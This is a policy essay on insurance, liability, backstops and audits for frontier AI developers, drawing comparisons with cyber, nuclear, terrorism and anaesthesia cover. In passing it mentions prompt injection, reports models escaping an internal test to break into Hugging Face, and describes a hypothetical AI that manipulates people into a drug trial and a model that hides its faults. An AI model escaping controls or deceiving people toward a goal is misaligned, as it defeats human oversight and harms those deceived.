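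Suppose an AI product injures one customer in 10,000 each year, at a cost of $100,000 per injury, or $10 per customer. If strict liability makes the seller pay, and its insurer pays out 71 percent of premiums in claims, the cover adds about $14 to the price. Customers get back an average of $10 in damages, and the other $4 goes on running the insurance. Each customer's average yearly cost, after damages, therefore rises from $10 to $14. Strict liability leaves customers better off only if it prevents more than about 29 percent of the injuries.

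Geistfeld's argument works best for everyday injuries to customers who have their own insurance, and is weaker for disasters that harm strangers, whose health insurance won't replace a closed business or a lost job. Weil and Arnold think the case for liability is strongest for extreme risks and for harm to people who have no contract with the developer, and Trout would apply strict liability only to a narrow set of catastrophes of that kind. A legislature could accept Geistfeld's point about ordinary accidents and still make developers strictly liable for rare catastrophes.

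Strict liability also gives an insurer more reason to prevent harm rather than hide fault. A liability insurer can cut its claims either by preventing harm or by making fault harder to prove, as cyber insurers' lawyers do when they discourage written reports. Hiding fault helps much less when victims don't have to prove it. Trout's example is workers' compensation, which made American employers clearly liable for injuries on the job in the 1910s. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, and he gives much of the credit to insurers' inspectors and engineers. The fall he cites begins more than a decade after the laws, though, and better machinery must explain some of it.

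### Cover large enough to matter

Developers do buy some insurance, but the limits are small compared with the harms people fear, and the richest companies can use captives, insurers that they own and that have little power over them. Trout adds that overconfident managers tend to buy less insurance than they should, so the developers that most need an outside check may be the least likely to seek one.

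The size of a policy also affects how closely the insurer examines the customer. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, but if twelve insurers each took $25 million, each share would be well below that threshold. Suppose an inspection cost $1 million and cut the yearly chance of a full loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would save the twelve insurers $3 million a year in expected losses but only $250,000 each, so no single insurer would pay for it.

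### Telling developers apart

Cyber insurers had few loss records, weak questionnaires and few technical staff, and most ended up basing prices on revenue and sector. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, because AI systems are harder to assess and nobody knows which safeguards work best. They cite a 2025 Accenture survey in which only 20 percent of companies were confident that they could secure their generative AI models, and an IBM study in which 13 percent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Of the companies with breaches, 97 percent lacked proper access controls.

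The IBM result arguably helps the other side. A control that nearly every victim lacked is an obvious one for an insurer to require, even if the insurer can't tell how much it helps without knowing how many unharmed companies also lacked it. Trout similarly argues that insurers can make cover conditional on a safeguard they don't know how to price, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. He suggests requiring AI vendors to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads.

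For a frontier developer, the equivalent might be a condition on how it guards its model weights or what tests it runs before a release. Schwarcz and Wolff say that experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency, testing and red teaming. An insurer could still build a minimum standard from these. The standard would exclude a reckless newcomer but do little to distinguish the leading developers, who all already do some of each.

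Trout also argues that AI is easier to study than some risks insurers have accepted, because anyone with access can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails, which nobody could do to a nuclear plant. This is a good answer to complaints about missing data on common failures, but it helps much less with disasters, because no test can measure their yearly probability. CSIS considers insurers' ignorance of what systems their customers run the most fundamental obstacle to AI insurance, and thinks the other obstacles would be easier to fix once insurers had fixed that one.

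Trout replies that even if insurers can't tell developers apart, a crude premium still rises with the scale of a company's business and so discourages it from expanding too fast. This matters because he thinks competition makes developers release too much too soon, as well as too carelessly. His reply is sound in principle, but the premiums are far too small. In the earlier example, a developer had one chance in 1,000 each year of causing $3 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $3 billion a year, or 3.7 percent of annual revenue of $81 billion. A charge that size might well slow a company down, but a $50 million premium is only one-sixtieth as large.

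A premium based on revenue also misses some of the most dangerous activity. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from an internal test, which earned nothing. An insurer could instead charge by the computing power a developer uses for training and testing. That premium would still be crude, but it would rise before a model went on sale.

Trout's last reply is that a public agency would struggle with the same ignorance, because most of the expertise sits inside the AI companies. Schwarcz and Wolff largely concede this, writing that regulators face many of the same challenges when they decide which safeguards to require. They favor regulators because regulators can make companies report incidents, test results and safeguards, while an insurer can request this information only from companies that want its cover. Trout also supports reporting rules, so the two sides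 differ here mainly over who should act on the information.

Insurers have an advantage over other private overseers because they lose their own capital if they misjudge a developer. Under Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" proposals, governments would license private organisations to certify developers. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that a developer could choose its own certifier, which would then have a reason to please it. An insurer also wants the developer's business, but the risk to its capital gives it a reason to be careful. How strong that reason is depends on the premium. If the insurer charges a yearly premium of 10 percent of the policy limit, it can profit from any developer whose yearly chance of a full claim is comfortably below 10 percent, which is a very lax standard for a company that might cause a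 catastrophe.

### What competition does to insurers

Brokers and customers pressured cyber insurers to keep their checks light, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to face the same pressure. Even if an insurer resisted, much of the benefit of making its customers safer would go to others. Trout, drawing on Abraham and Schwarcz, explains that once an insurer has paid to reduce a customer's risk, a rival that paid nothing can offer that customer a lower price. The customer might also decide that it no longer needs insurance.

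The same problem discourages research. Suppose a study costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of claims across the market. An insurer with a fifth of the market would save $6 million, so it wouldn't pay for the study alone. If five such insurers split the cost, each would pay $2 million and save $6 million. Car and fire insurers funded research jointly. Trout also cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses.

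If developers are liable only for negligence, a monopoly insurer could have a reason not to raise safety standards. Courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer covering every developer would gain from making the laggards meet the usual standard, but it might lose from raising that standard, because all its customers would then owe more when they fell short. Trout thinks strict liability would remove much of this incentive.

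Unusually few insurers want frontier developers' business, so insurers have little need to undercut one another, and a developer that dislikes one insurer's conditions may not find another insurer. But the developer can go without cover more easily than most firms can. Insurers also have reason to hold back from regulating developers because courts can hold them liable for safety services they provide badly.

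### Whether developers would respond

Trout gives several reasons why developers take too little care. They are racing for a very large market. Each pays the full cost of its safety research but shares the benefit with rivals, and an accident at one company would damage the reputation of all. Young companies also tend to neglect rare disasters. Finally, developers face what economists call the winner's curse, in which the most optimistic one releases the model. Suppose five developers estimate the chance that a new model causes a disaster at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percent, the true figure is 3 percent, and each would release the model only if it believed the chance was below 2 percent. The developer with the 1 percent estimate releases it.

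Overconfidence is the easiest of these problems for insurance to address, because an insurer that isn't in the race can supply a second estimate of the risk. The race itself is harder to address because it depends on what other insurers do. If insurers required six weeks of testing from every developer, none would lose ground, but a developer whose insurer alone required it would probably switch insurers or drop its cover.

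Safety research is harder still. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil says that liability alone can't solve this problem, because the benefits of the research spread far beyond the company that pays for it. An insurer of all the developers would capture more of those benefits, but only up to its policy limits. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent yearly chance of a $500 million claim. The insurer would expect to pay $25 million a year, so research that cut the risk by a fifth would save it $5 million a year, which might fund a small team.

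Studies of other industries do show customers responding to insurers. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer still. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have made firms more careless in some cases and slightly more careful in others. Insurance against large leaks and oil spills seems to have reduced them, which supports Trout's view that insurers do more good with rare, severe risks. But a company worth more than $1 trillion can ignore an insurer more easily than drivers or owners of underground storage tanks can.

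### Harms beyond the policy

Developers' policies almost certainly exclude several of the worst disasters. Removing those exclusions would only partly fix insurers' incentives. An insurer with a $500 million limit loses the same amount from a $500 million accident as from a $3 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to care which one happens.

The developer's own incentive to prevent harm also stops growing once the damages would bankrupt it. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil's article in Noema, proposes punitive damages, which exceed what the victim lost and could make a developer pay in a smaller case for the larger danger it had created. They would strengthen deterrence but might weaken the insurer's role, because some American states don't let insurers pay them.

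Other harms fall outside liability. Trout's example is the decline of American newsrooms, which had so many interacting causes that nobody could say who should sue whom. If AI slowly damaged an institution in this way, insurers would receive no claims and have no reason to act. Human extinction is also uninsurable, but Trout expects measures against smaller catastrophes to reduce that risk too, as long as the two have related causes. This is plausible for theft of model weights. It is less plausible for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do great harm, because there might be no smaller catastrophe to learn from.

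### Three industries that became safer

Cyber insurance can serve as a precedent for success or failure. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated, because AI cover will grow as cyber cover did. They value the American cyber market at $16.6 billion, more than twice the figure state regulators report. Schwarcz and Wolff call the same market a failure because it did little to improve security. These views are compatible, because a market can grow without making anyone safer. Anaesthesia, cars and electrical goods all became safer with some help from insurers, and comparing them with cyber helps show what AI insurers would need.

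Anaesthesia is probably the clearest case of insurers helping to improve safety. American malpractice insurers opened their files to the Closed Claims Project, which collects standard summaries of finished lawsuits against anaesthetists. The files were useful because they held detailed records and investigations of each injury in one place, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2001). Lawsuits tend to involve severe injuries, so the project could tackle those first. Trout and colleagues say that the resulting best practices helped bring about a sharp fall in deaths and made insurance easier to get. The American Society of Anesthesiologists also reports a marked fall in injuries, along with lower premiums.

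More recent figures are consistent with this. Between 2010 and 2019, claims fell from 4.9 to 3.2 per 100 anaesthetists, the largest fall of any specialty, according to APSF's *Anesthesiology Continues to Improve Patient Safety* (2021). APSF calls this an indirect indicator, since a patient can be injured without suing. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, counted 496 claims closed in 2007–2012 and 459 in 2013–2018 in its *Anesthesiology Closed Claims Study*, excluding tooth damage. That is a fall of only 7 percent, and the number of anaesthetists it insured may have changed between the two periods.

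Insurers deserve only part of the credit for safer anaesthesia. Volunteer anaesthetists collected the data, and their society paid for the work. *Closed medical negligence claims can drive patient safety and reduce litigation* credits medical societies in anaesthesia and obstetrics with using claims to improve safety. Doctors in other specialties also have malpractice insurance, yet the insurer Coverys, in *A Call for Action* (2020), asked after ten years of claims why patient safety had not improved more. If insurance alone had made anaesthesia safer, it should have made the rest of medicine equally safer. Baker and Silver, in *How Liability Insurers Protect Patients and Improve Safety*, give insurers a larger role and describe several ways insurers helped persuade the medical profession that safety takes more than careful doctors. On the fairest reading, insurers supplied evidence that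 nobody else had, and a profession that wanted to improve used it.

The most impressive figure is for car safety, where American deaths per mile driven fell by 90 percent over the twentieth century. Trout says that insurers contributed by funding crash ratings and lobbying for airbags. They can't have caused most of the fall, because the ratings came only after the Second World War, and better roads, seat belts, medical care and drink-driving laws also saved lives. Insurance also worked against safety, since a 2004 study that Trout cites found strong evidence of moral hazard as more drivers became insured.

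Insurers changed cars by insuring drivers rather than carmakers. They saw which cars injured people and published ratings that buyers and lawmakers could use. AI insurers could try to influence developers the same way. An insurer of 10,000 firms that use AI could report which models cause the most claims per million uses, and a developer might care more about a bad public rating than about its own premium.

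Electrical standards came about in a similar way. After insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories, a buyer or building inspector could look for a certificate without understanding the wiring. Insurers clearly deserve much of the credit for the standards, but it is much harder to say how many fires the standards prevented, because the use of electricity was growing quickly at the same time.

### Where frontier AI falls

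The three industries share several features that cyber insurance lacked.

| Feature | Anaesthesia, cars and electrical goods | Cyber | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do losses come to light? | Usually, because injuries, crashes and fires are hard to hide | Often not | Large accidents do, but misuse and near misses often don't |
| Does the hazard adapt to defences? | Mostly no | Yes | Attackers do, while accidents mostly don't |
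| How long does a lesson stay useful? | Often for years or decades | Sometimes for months | Perhaps only until the next model |
| How many similar cases are there? | Very many | Many, but with few shared records | A handful of developers and no catastrophe so far |
| Who turned losses into standards? | A medical society, an industry institute and a testing laboratory | Mostly individual insurers | No joint body with claims data |

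Frontier AI looks more like cyber on most of these, and in one respect it is worse. Anaesthetists could study the most serious injuries because many had already occurred. Claims against AI developers so far concern copyright, defamation and harm to individual users, and they provide little evidence about the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen. An insurer of frontier developers would have to rely on engineers' judgement, as insurers do for other rare disasters.

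The most hopeful difference is that many AI failures are accidents, so fixing them doesn't provoke an opponent into finding a way round the fix. The last row of the table is the only one that insurers and developers could change themselves. AI insurers could pool their claims records from the start, which cyber insurers failed to do. Lessons from old claims would still go out of date just as quickly, so a shared database would help most with failures that recur from one model to the next.

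### Would private rules crowd out public ones?

Schwarcz and Wolff also worry about what governments might neglect while they wait for insurers. They blame officials' faith in insurers for Congress's long delay in requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks, and they think a similar delay over AI would waste a decade.

Officials certainly waited, but the delay could have had other causes, since companies had their own reasons to oppose reporting. Public rules and private insurance can also grow together, as breach notification laws and cyber insurance did. Insurance is most likely to crowd out regulation when officials treat it as a reason to do nothing, as some American officials seem to have done with cybersecurity.

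Trout accepts that effective private oversight could leave governments without people who understand AI, but he replies that private and government oversight often support each other. Industries police themselves better when they fear that the government will step in, and insurers sometimes develop a safety measure and then lobby to make it compulsory, as they did with airbags. This would work for AI only if the government kept enough expertise to make the threat of intervention credible and to judge what insurers proposed.

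Insurers might also use their influence to weaken liability law. If developers had to buy insurance, their insurers would gain from limits on what developers owed. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people oppose such limits, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. These points are only partly reassuring, because AI developers would lobby for the limits too, with far more money.

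Light public rules can also displace liability. Some commentators want to protect developers from lawsuits if they publish information about their models and accept outside audits. Weil and Arnold call this a risky and historically unusual bargain, because a developer would have much less reason to take any precaution that the rules didn't name. Its insurer would also have less reason to ask for one. Reporting rules that leave liability in place avoid this problem, and Schwarcz and Wolff support them, as does Trout. An agency could use the reports to write better rules, and an underwriter could use them to decide which developers to refuse.

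## Mandates, mutuals and government backstops

In the 1950s American utilities largely refused to build nuclear power stations because they could not buy affordable insurance against an accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which was meant to guarantee money for victims and remove the threat of ruinous lawsuits that deterred private companies. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. The main proposals for insuring AI catastrophes borrow heavily from the Act.

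### How the nuclear system works

At first, private insurers could offer $60 million of nuclear cover. The government promised another $500 million and limited the industry's liability for one accident to the total, $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's own. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal promise effectively ended for large reactors in November 1982, when the 80th of them received its licence and the industry's funds passed $560 million.

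The current amounts come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Site policy | Private insurers | First $500 million |
| Industry layer | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5 percent more, about $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody in advance | Whatever Congress approves |

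The industry layer is money that reactor owners have promised to pay only after an accident. They owe no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

The Act also simplifies lawsuits. The reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public, even if a supplier was at fault, and gives up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers don't have to hold capital against the same accident several times over.

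The largest test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers' adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million that insurers then had available. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

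Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because it spares owners the full cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit for a similar American accident at $47.8 billion. The government has paid nothing for accidents at large reactors, but an owner whose liability is capped still has less at stake than one who is liable for all the damage.

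### Inspectors and peers

Private insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, because there were too few reactors for any one company to spread the risk. It is the only seller of nuclear liability cover, and Arceneaux and colleagues report that it has avoided the swings between cheap and scarce cover that affect nearly every other kind of insurance. Its engineers inspect each plant, and it charges more where they find problems. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. The correlation is good evidence that insurers can tell safer plants from less safe ones even with very few claims.

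But after inflation, the pool's maximum cover is not substantially higher than it was in 1957. It now charges an average of $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, or 0.22 percent of the policy limit. The insurers who spoke to Trout about catastrophic AI cover suggested prices 27 to 45 times higher.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an owner might be unable to pay to clean up its own site, so it began to require insurance for that too, now at least $1.06 billion per site. The only seller is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, which means its policyholders own it. NEIL's members must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took them to the utility's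 board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs as a result.

Owners have reason to accept this scrutiny, since each could owe $158 million per reactor for another owner's accident, and one disaster could turn the public against them all. It is hard to say how much the insurance arrangements improved plant safety, though, because owners also feared a regulator that could shut them down.

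### One accident in 400 reactor-years or in 20,000

In 1975 a government-commissioned study estimated that a reactor would suffer serious core damage about once in 20,000 years of operation. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) analysed insurers' premiums and found, according to Trout, that insurers were assuming a rate of about once in 400 years, fifty times higher. Trout cites a 1992 study of actual accidents that found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

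American reactors had operated for very roughly 500 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The chance of at least one serious accident by then was about 71 percent if the true rate was one per 400 reactor-years, and about 2.5 percent if it was one per 20,000.

American reactors have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. At the insurers' estimated rate of one per 400 reactor-years, there would have been about ten. Either the plants became much safer, perhaps partly because of the inspections, or the estimate was too high from the start.

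The risk estimate implied by nuclear premiums could have been too high because premiums cover more than large claims. Today's $1.1 million premium would pay for one full $500 million claim every 455 years, but some of it goes to inspectors, small claims and a return for investors, so a calculation that ignored those costs would exaggerate the danger. Reading the 6 to 10 percent that insurers suggest for AI as a probability would also exaggerate the danger, because that figure is mostly the cost of capital. The nuclear case suggests that people with money at stake can be usefully more cautious than official experts, but not that their prices measure a rare risk precisely.

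### Terrorism cover after 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers bore $32.5 billion. Insurers and their reinsurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. O'Hare Airport in Chicago saw its premium per dollar of cover rise more than 275-fold, according to Trout.

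Trout and colleagues describe how this hurt businesses that had lost nothing in the attacks. Major building projects halted because many bank loans required the borrower to have insurance, and a lack of cover grounded airlines. They think the same could happen with AI, because insurers carry a lot of silent AI cover and might all withdraw it after the first catastrophe.

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, and in return the US government shares the largest losses. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer first pays claims worth up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government pays 80 percent of claims above that, as long as the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first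 $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total. The government would pay the other $400 million. The programme does not cover losses above $100 billion a year.

Insurers returned to the market, and a terrorism risk modelling industry developed. But Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The government charges insurers nothing in advance. It can recover money later through a surcharge on commercial policyholders, but careful and careless landlords pay the same rate.

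### The cyber backstop that Congress never created

The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the terrorism programme applies to standalone cyber policies, but officials must certify that an attack was an act of terrorism before it pays out. An accident like the CrowdStrike outage could not qualify, and a state attack like NotPetya might not either.

In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the Treasury and CISA to assess whether catastrophic cyber losses warranted a federal response. The Treasury asked for public comments that autumn, and the White House promised in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy to study the question. Congress has not created a programme.

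The most likely reason the US government has not created a cyber backstop is that no disaster has forced it to act. The terrorism insurance law followed an attack that depleted insurers' reserves and stalled construction, whereas cyber insurers have been profitable since 2022 and their customers' prices have fallen. Insurers have also kept their exposure small with low limits and exclusions, so a backstop would mostly help their customers, who rarely lobby for one. Deciding what a backstop should cover would also be hard. A programme that covered only attacks would need somebody to attribute them, which proved difficult in the war exclusion cases, while one that also covered accidents would have the public paying for damage from a software company's faulty update.

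A government that did offer a backstop could limit it to insurers that require multi-factor authentication and offline backups, and to victims who hand over a forensic report. Unlike the demands that cyber insurers made while cover was scarce, a federal programme's conditions would apply to every participating insurer in every year, so no insurer would lose customers by enforcing them.

### Two mandates for AI

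Trout thinks that the frontier AI industry needs a law requiring developers to buy insurance, but that a badly designed law would achieve almost nothing. He compares two versions.

| Feature | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, mostly small and frequent | Specific catastrophes |
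| Minimum policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many, including catastrophes | None for the named catastrophes, such as failure of critical infrastructure or attacks with biological weapons |
| Who may sell the cover | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own captive | Only insurers with a strong financial rating, and no captive that insures only its parent |

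Trout expects that under the broad mandate, several insurers would compete for the business, set rough prices and wait to see what claims arrive. Each policy would be too small to justify much inspection. The largest developers would use their captive insurers.

The narrow mandate forces insurers to study catastrophes in advance, because a single claim could cost them $2 billion. Trout's proposal bars captive insurers because they have little power over their parent companies, and because smaller rivals might find no market for cover if the largest companies insured themselves. The nuclear law, as published on OpenJurist, is more lenient and lets a reactor owner count self-insurance towards the first layer of protection.

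Private insurers would probably not sell $2 billion of cover, so a mandate for that amount might on its own halt AI development, which Trout calls a pyrrhic victory. He would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to impose a joint underwriting association if they didn't. Insurers would have to join this pool, which would charge developers more.

He prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and would benefit from safety research that helped all of them. It could also ease the shortage of AI expertise among insurers by borrowing engineers from the developers, as nuclear bodies do from utilities. Because it would probably be the only seller, no rival could win customers by asking fewer questions.

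### Five rivals in one mutual

Suppose five developers form a mutual that promises to pay up to $2 billion for a catastrophe, and they contribute equally after the event, as reactor owners do. If one developer causes $2 billion of harm, it pays $400 million and the other four pay $1.6 billion between them. Because it bears only a fifth of the cost, it has less incentive to take care than it would without the mutual. The other four could each lose $400 million, so they have a reason to monitor it. The mutual reduces harm only if this monitoring prevents more harm than the moral hazard causes.

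The sums are also small for these companies. $400 million is about 0.5% of the $79 billion Anthropic raised in its 2026 share sale. If private insurers paid the first $500 million, each of the five companies would have to promise more than $3 billion to match the $16.3 billion of coverage for each nuclear site. Reactor owners can promise less for each reactor because the total is divided among 95 reactors.

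Members might also be unable to pay what they promised when victims needed it. A utility can still sell electricity the day after a competitor's meltdown. After an AI catastrophe, however, customers might abandon every developer at once, or governments might shut down all the most capable models, leaving members short of money. The mutual could collect more in advance, but that would tie up members' capital. Trout and colleagues expect a mutual to need help from reinsurers, catastrophe bonds and the government.

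A mutual would also give the leading developers an official reason to meet, share technical information and agree on conditions for entering the market. They could use it to keep out newcomers by requiring tests that only a rich company could afford, or to agree on standards that suited them. Trout (2024) suggests regulating premiums if a pool has a monopoly, or letting a mutual and an insurers' pool compete, as nuclear insurers do for some kinds of cover. Neither remedy would prevent developers from agreeing on lax standards, so a public regulator would have to watch for them and have enough expertise to recognise them.

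Cost is less of a problem if the mandate stays narrow. A $2 billion policy with a 10 percent premium would cost $200 million a year, twice Cohere's 2025 revenue, but Trout would apply the mandate only to companies at the frontier and suggests scaling the requirement if lawmakers extend it to smaller ones. Nuclear law already scales its requirement by reactor size. Reactors of less than 100 megawatts need at most $74 million of cover, and the government pays for further damage up to $560 million. The harder problem is that a company just below the threshold would face a sudden nine-figure bill for making a slightly better model.

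### The government's layer

Trout (2024) proposes capping a developer's liability at a fixed sum for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. In exchange for the cap, the developer would be liable without proof of fault, and victims could sue nobody else.

He answers the objection that a limit weakens the reason to take care by noting that every company's liability already stops at what it can pay. A limit set well above that sum, with insurance to match, would leave victims better off and the developer no less careful. He doubts that a limit much greater than $200 billion would make developers more careful, though it might make them scale back their activity. His argument is reasonable as long as the limit exceeds the company's wealth. Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion, so a $200 billion limit could protect money that victims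 might otherwise have recovered.

The law would also have to define the event. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident. Radiation is measurable and comes from a known place, but someone investigating an AI incident may have to work out whether a criminal could have built a weapon without a model's help. Trout suggests defining events by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat and what was damaged, but the parties could dispute each of these in court.

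Trout and colleagues favour a government backstop for losses above the limit, and CSIS recommends that Congress prepare one in stages, on the nuclear model. The strongest argument for a backstop is that the government will probably pay anyway. Voters would expect it to help victims and perhaps rescue the industry, and developers know that. If the government promises the money in advance, it can ask for something in return, and Trout and colleagues suggest premiums, security requirements and more openness about models. The government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons or hacking, which no private tester could produce.

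A government backstop modeled on the one for terrorism insurance would let developers and their insurers pass their worst risks to taxpayers without charge. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes avoiding this by making developers buy a government indemnity priced according to their risk. The government would survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each company was to cause a disaster. To encourage honesty, it would reward answers that were more common than the experts had predicted. The fees would help fund safety research.

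The developer in the earlier example, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $3 trillion of harm, would pay a fee of $3 billion a year. If the developer halved the risk and the experts noticed, it would save $1.5 billion a year, far more than any private insurer could offer. But the fee is only as accurate as the survey. If half the experts put the chance at 1 in 100 and the other half at 1 in 100,000, averaging their estimates gives a fee of about $15 billion, nearly all of it due to the higher estimate, so developers would have a strong interest in who was on the panel.

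No fee or fund can compensate people for a catastrophe that kills most of them. Payment for such harms matters only if it changes what developers do beforehand, so a scheme that only guarantees money for victims is not enough.

### Punitive damages for a near miss

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He thinks a limit on liability makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make a powerful AI system safe, so developers need to fear being liable for the full cost of the harm they cause.

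The punitive damages he proposes would apply to smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers, manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. A court could add punitive damages for the danger the case revealed, which is that the developer had released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal.

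The size of the award depends on how often near misses occur. If there are N near misses for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would do harm H, each near miss should cost the developer H/N on top of ordinary damages. With 1,000 near misses for each $3 trillion catastrophe, that is $3 billion a case, which a large developer could pay. With only ten, it is $300 billion a case, which would bankrupt most large developers and leave part of the risk unpunished. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses prove rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

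Near misses would mostly come from clumsy models, and might never come from a model that hid its faults until it could do great harm. Courts would also have to estimate H and N, and juries would be guessing, since experts' estimates differ by factors of a thousand.

Punitive damages fit badly with the other proposals. The nuclear law bars them in at least some cases, and Trout and colleagues note that limiting them would make AI liability easier to insure. A developer facing $3 billion in punitive damages over a near miss would also have a reason not to disclose it. Cyber lawyers already discourage written reports when far less money is at stake, so Weil's proposal probably needs a law that makes developers report incidents.

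### Reports and audits without insurers

Governments could require those reports, and independent audits, without involving insurers. CSIS recommends an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and calls it the cheapest of its proposals and the one the others depend on. It also wants governments to license independent organisations to verify how companies manage their AI. CSIS hopes insurers will use both, but both can work without them.

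In their 2025 versions, two California bills dealt with AI auditing, but neither required developers to buy insurance. SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have a defence in injury lawsuits. Weil and Arnold call this kind of bargain risky. It would also reduce developers' need for insurance, since a developer with a good defence has less liability to insure. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. It would not change liability, but regulating auditors does not by itself make frontier developers hire them.

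An audit requirement is a much cheaper way to get a developer inspected than insurance. In the earlier example, a $500 million policy cost $50 million a year, of which $45 million was investors' return on their capital. A law could require a $5 million audit, assign the auditor so that the developer couldn't shop around, and apply to companies that would rather go uninsured. The law would need a serious penalty. California's existing limit of $1 million per violation is less than the audit would cost.

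The extra $45 million pays investors to risk their own money on the quality of the inspection. An auditor that misses a fault may lose its reputation or its licence, but it won't owe the victims $500 million. Insurance also provides money for the victims, which an audit does not. A legislature could get much of the benefit of both by requiring audits now, while the leading developers can still pay large claims themselves, and adding compulsory cover for catastrophes they could not pay for. The first underwriters could then use the audit reports to assess the risk.
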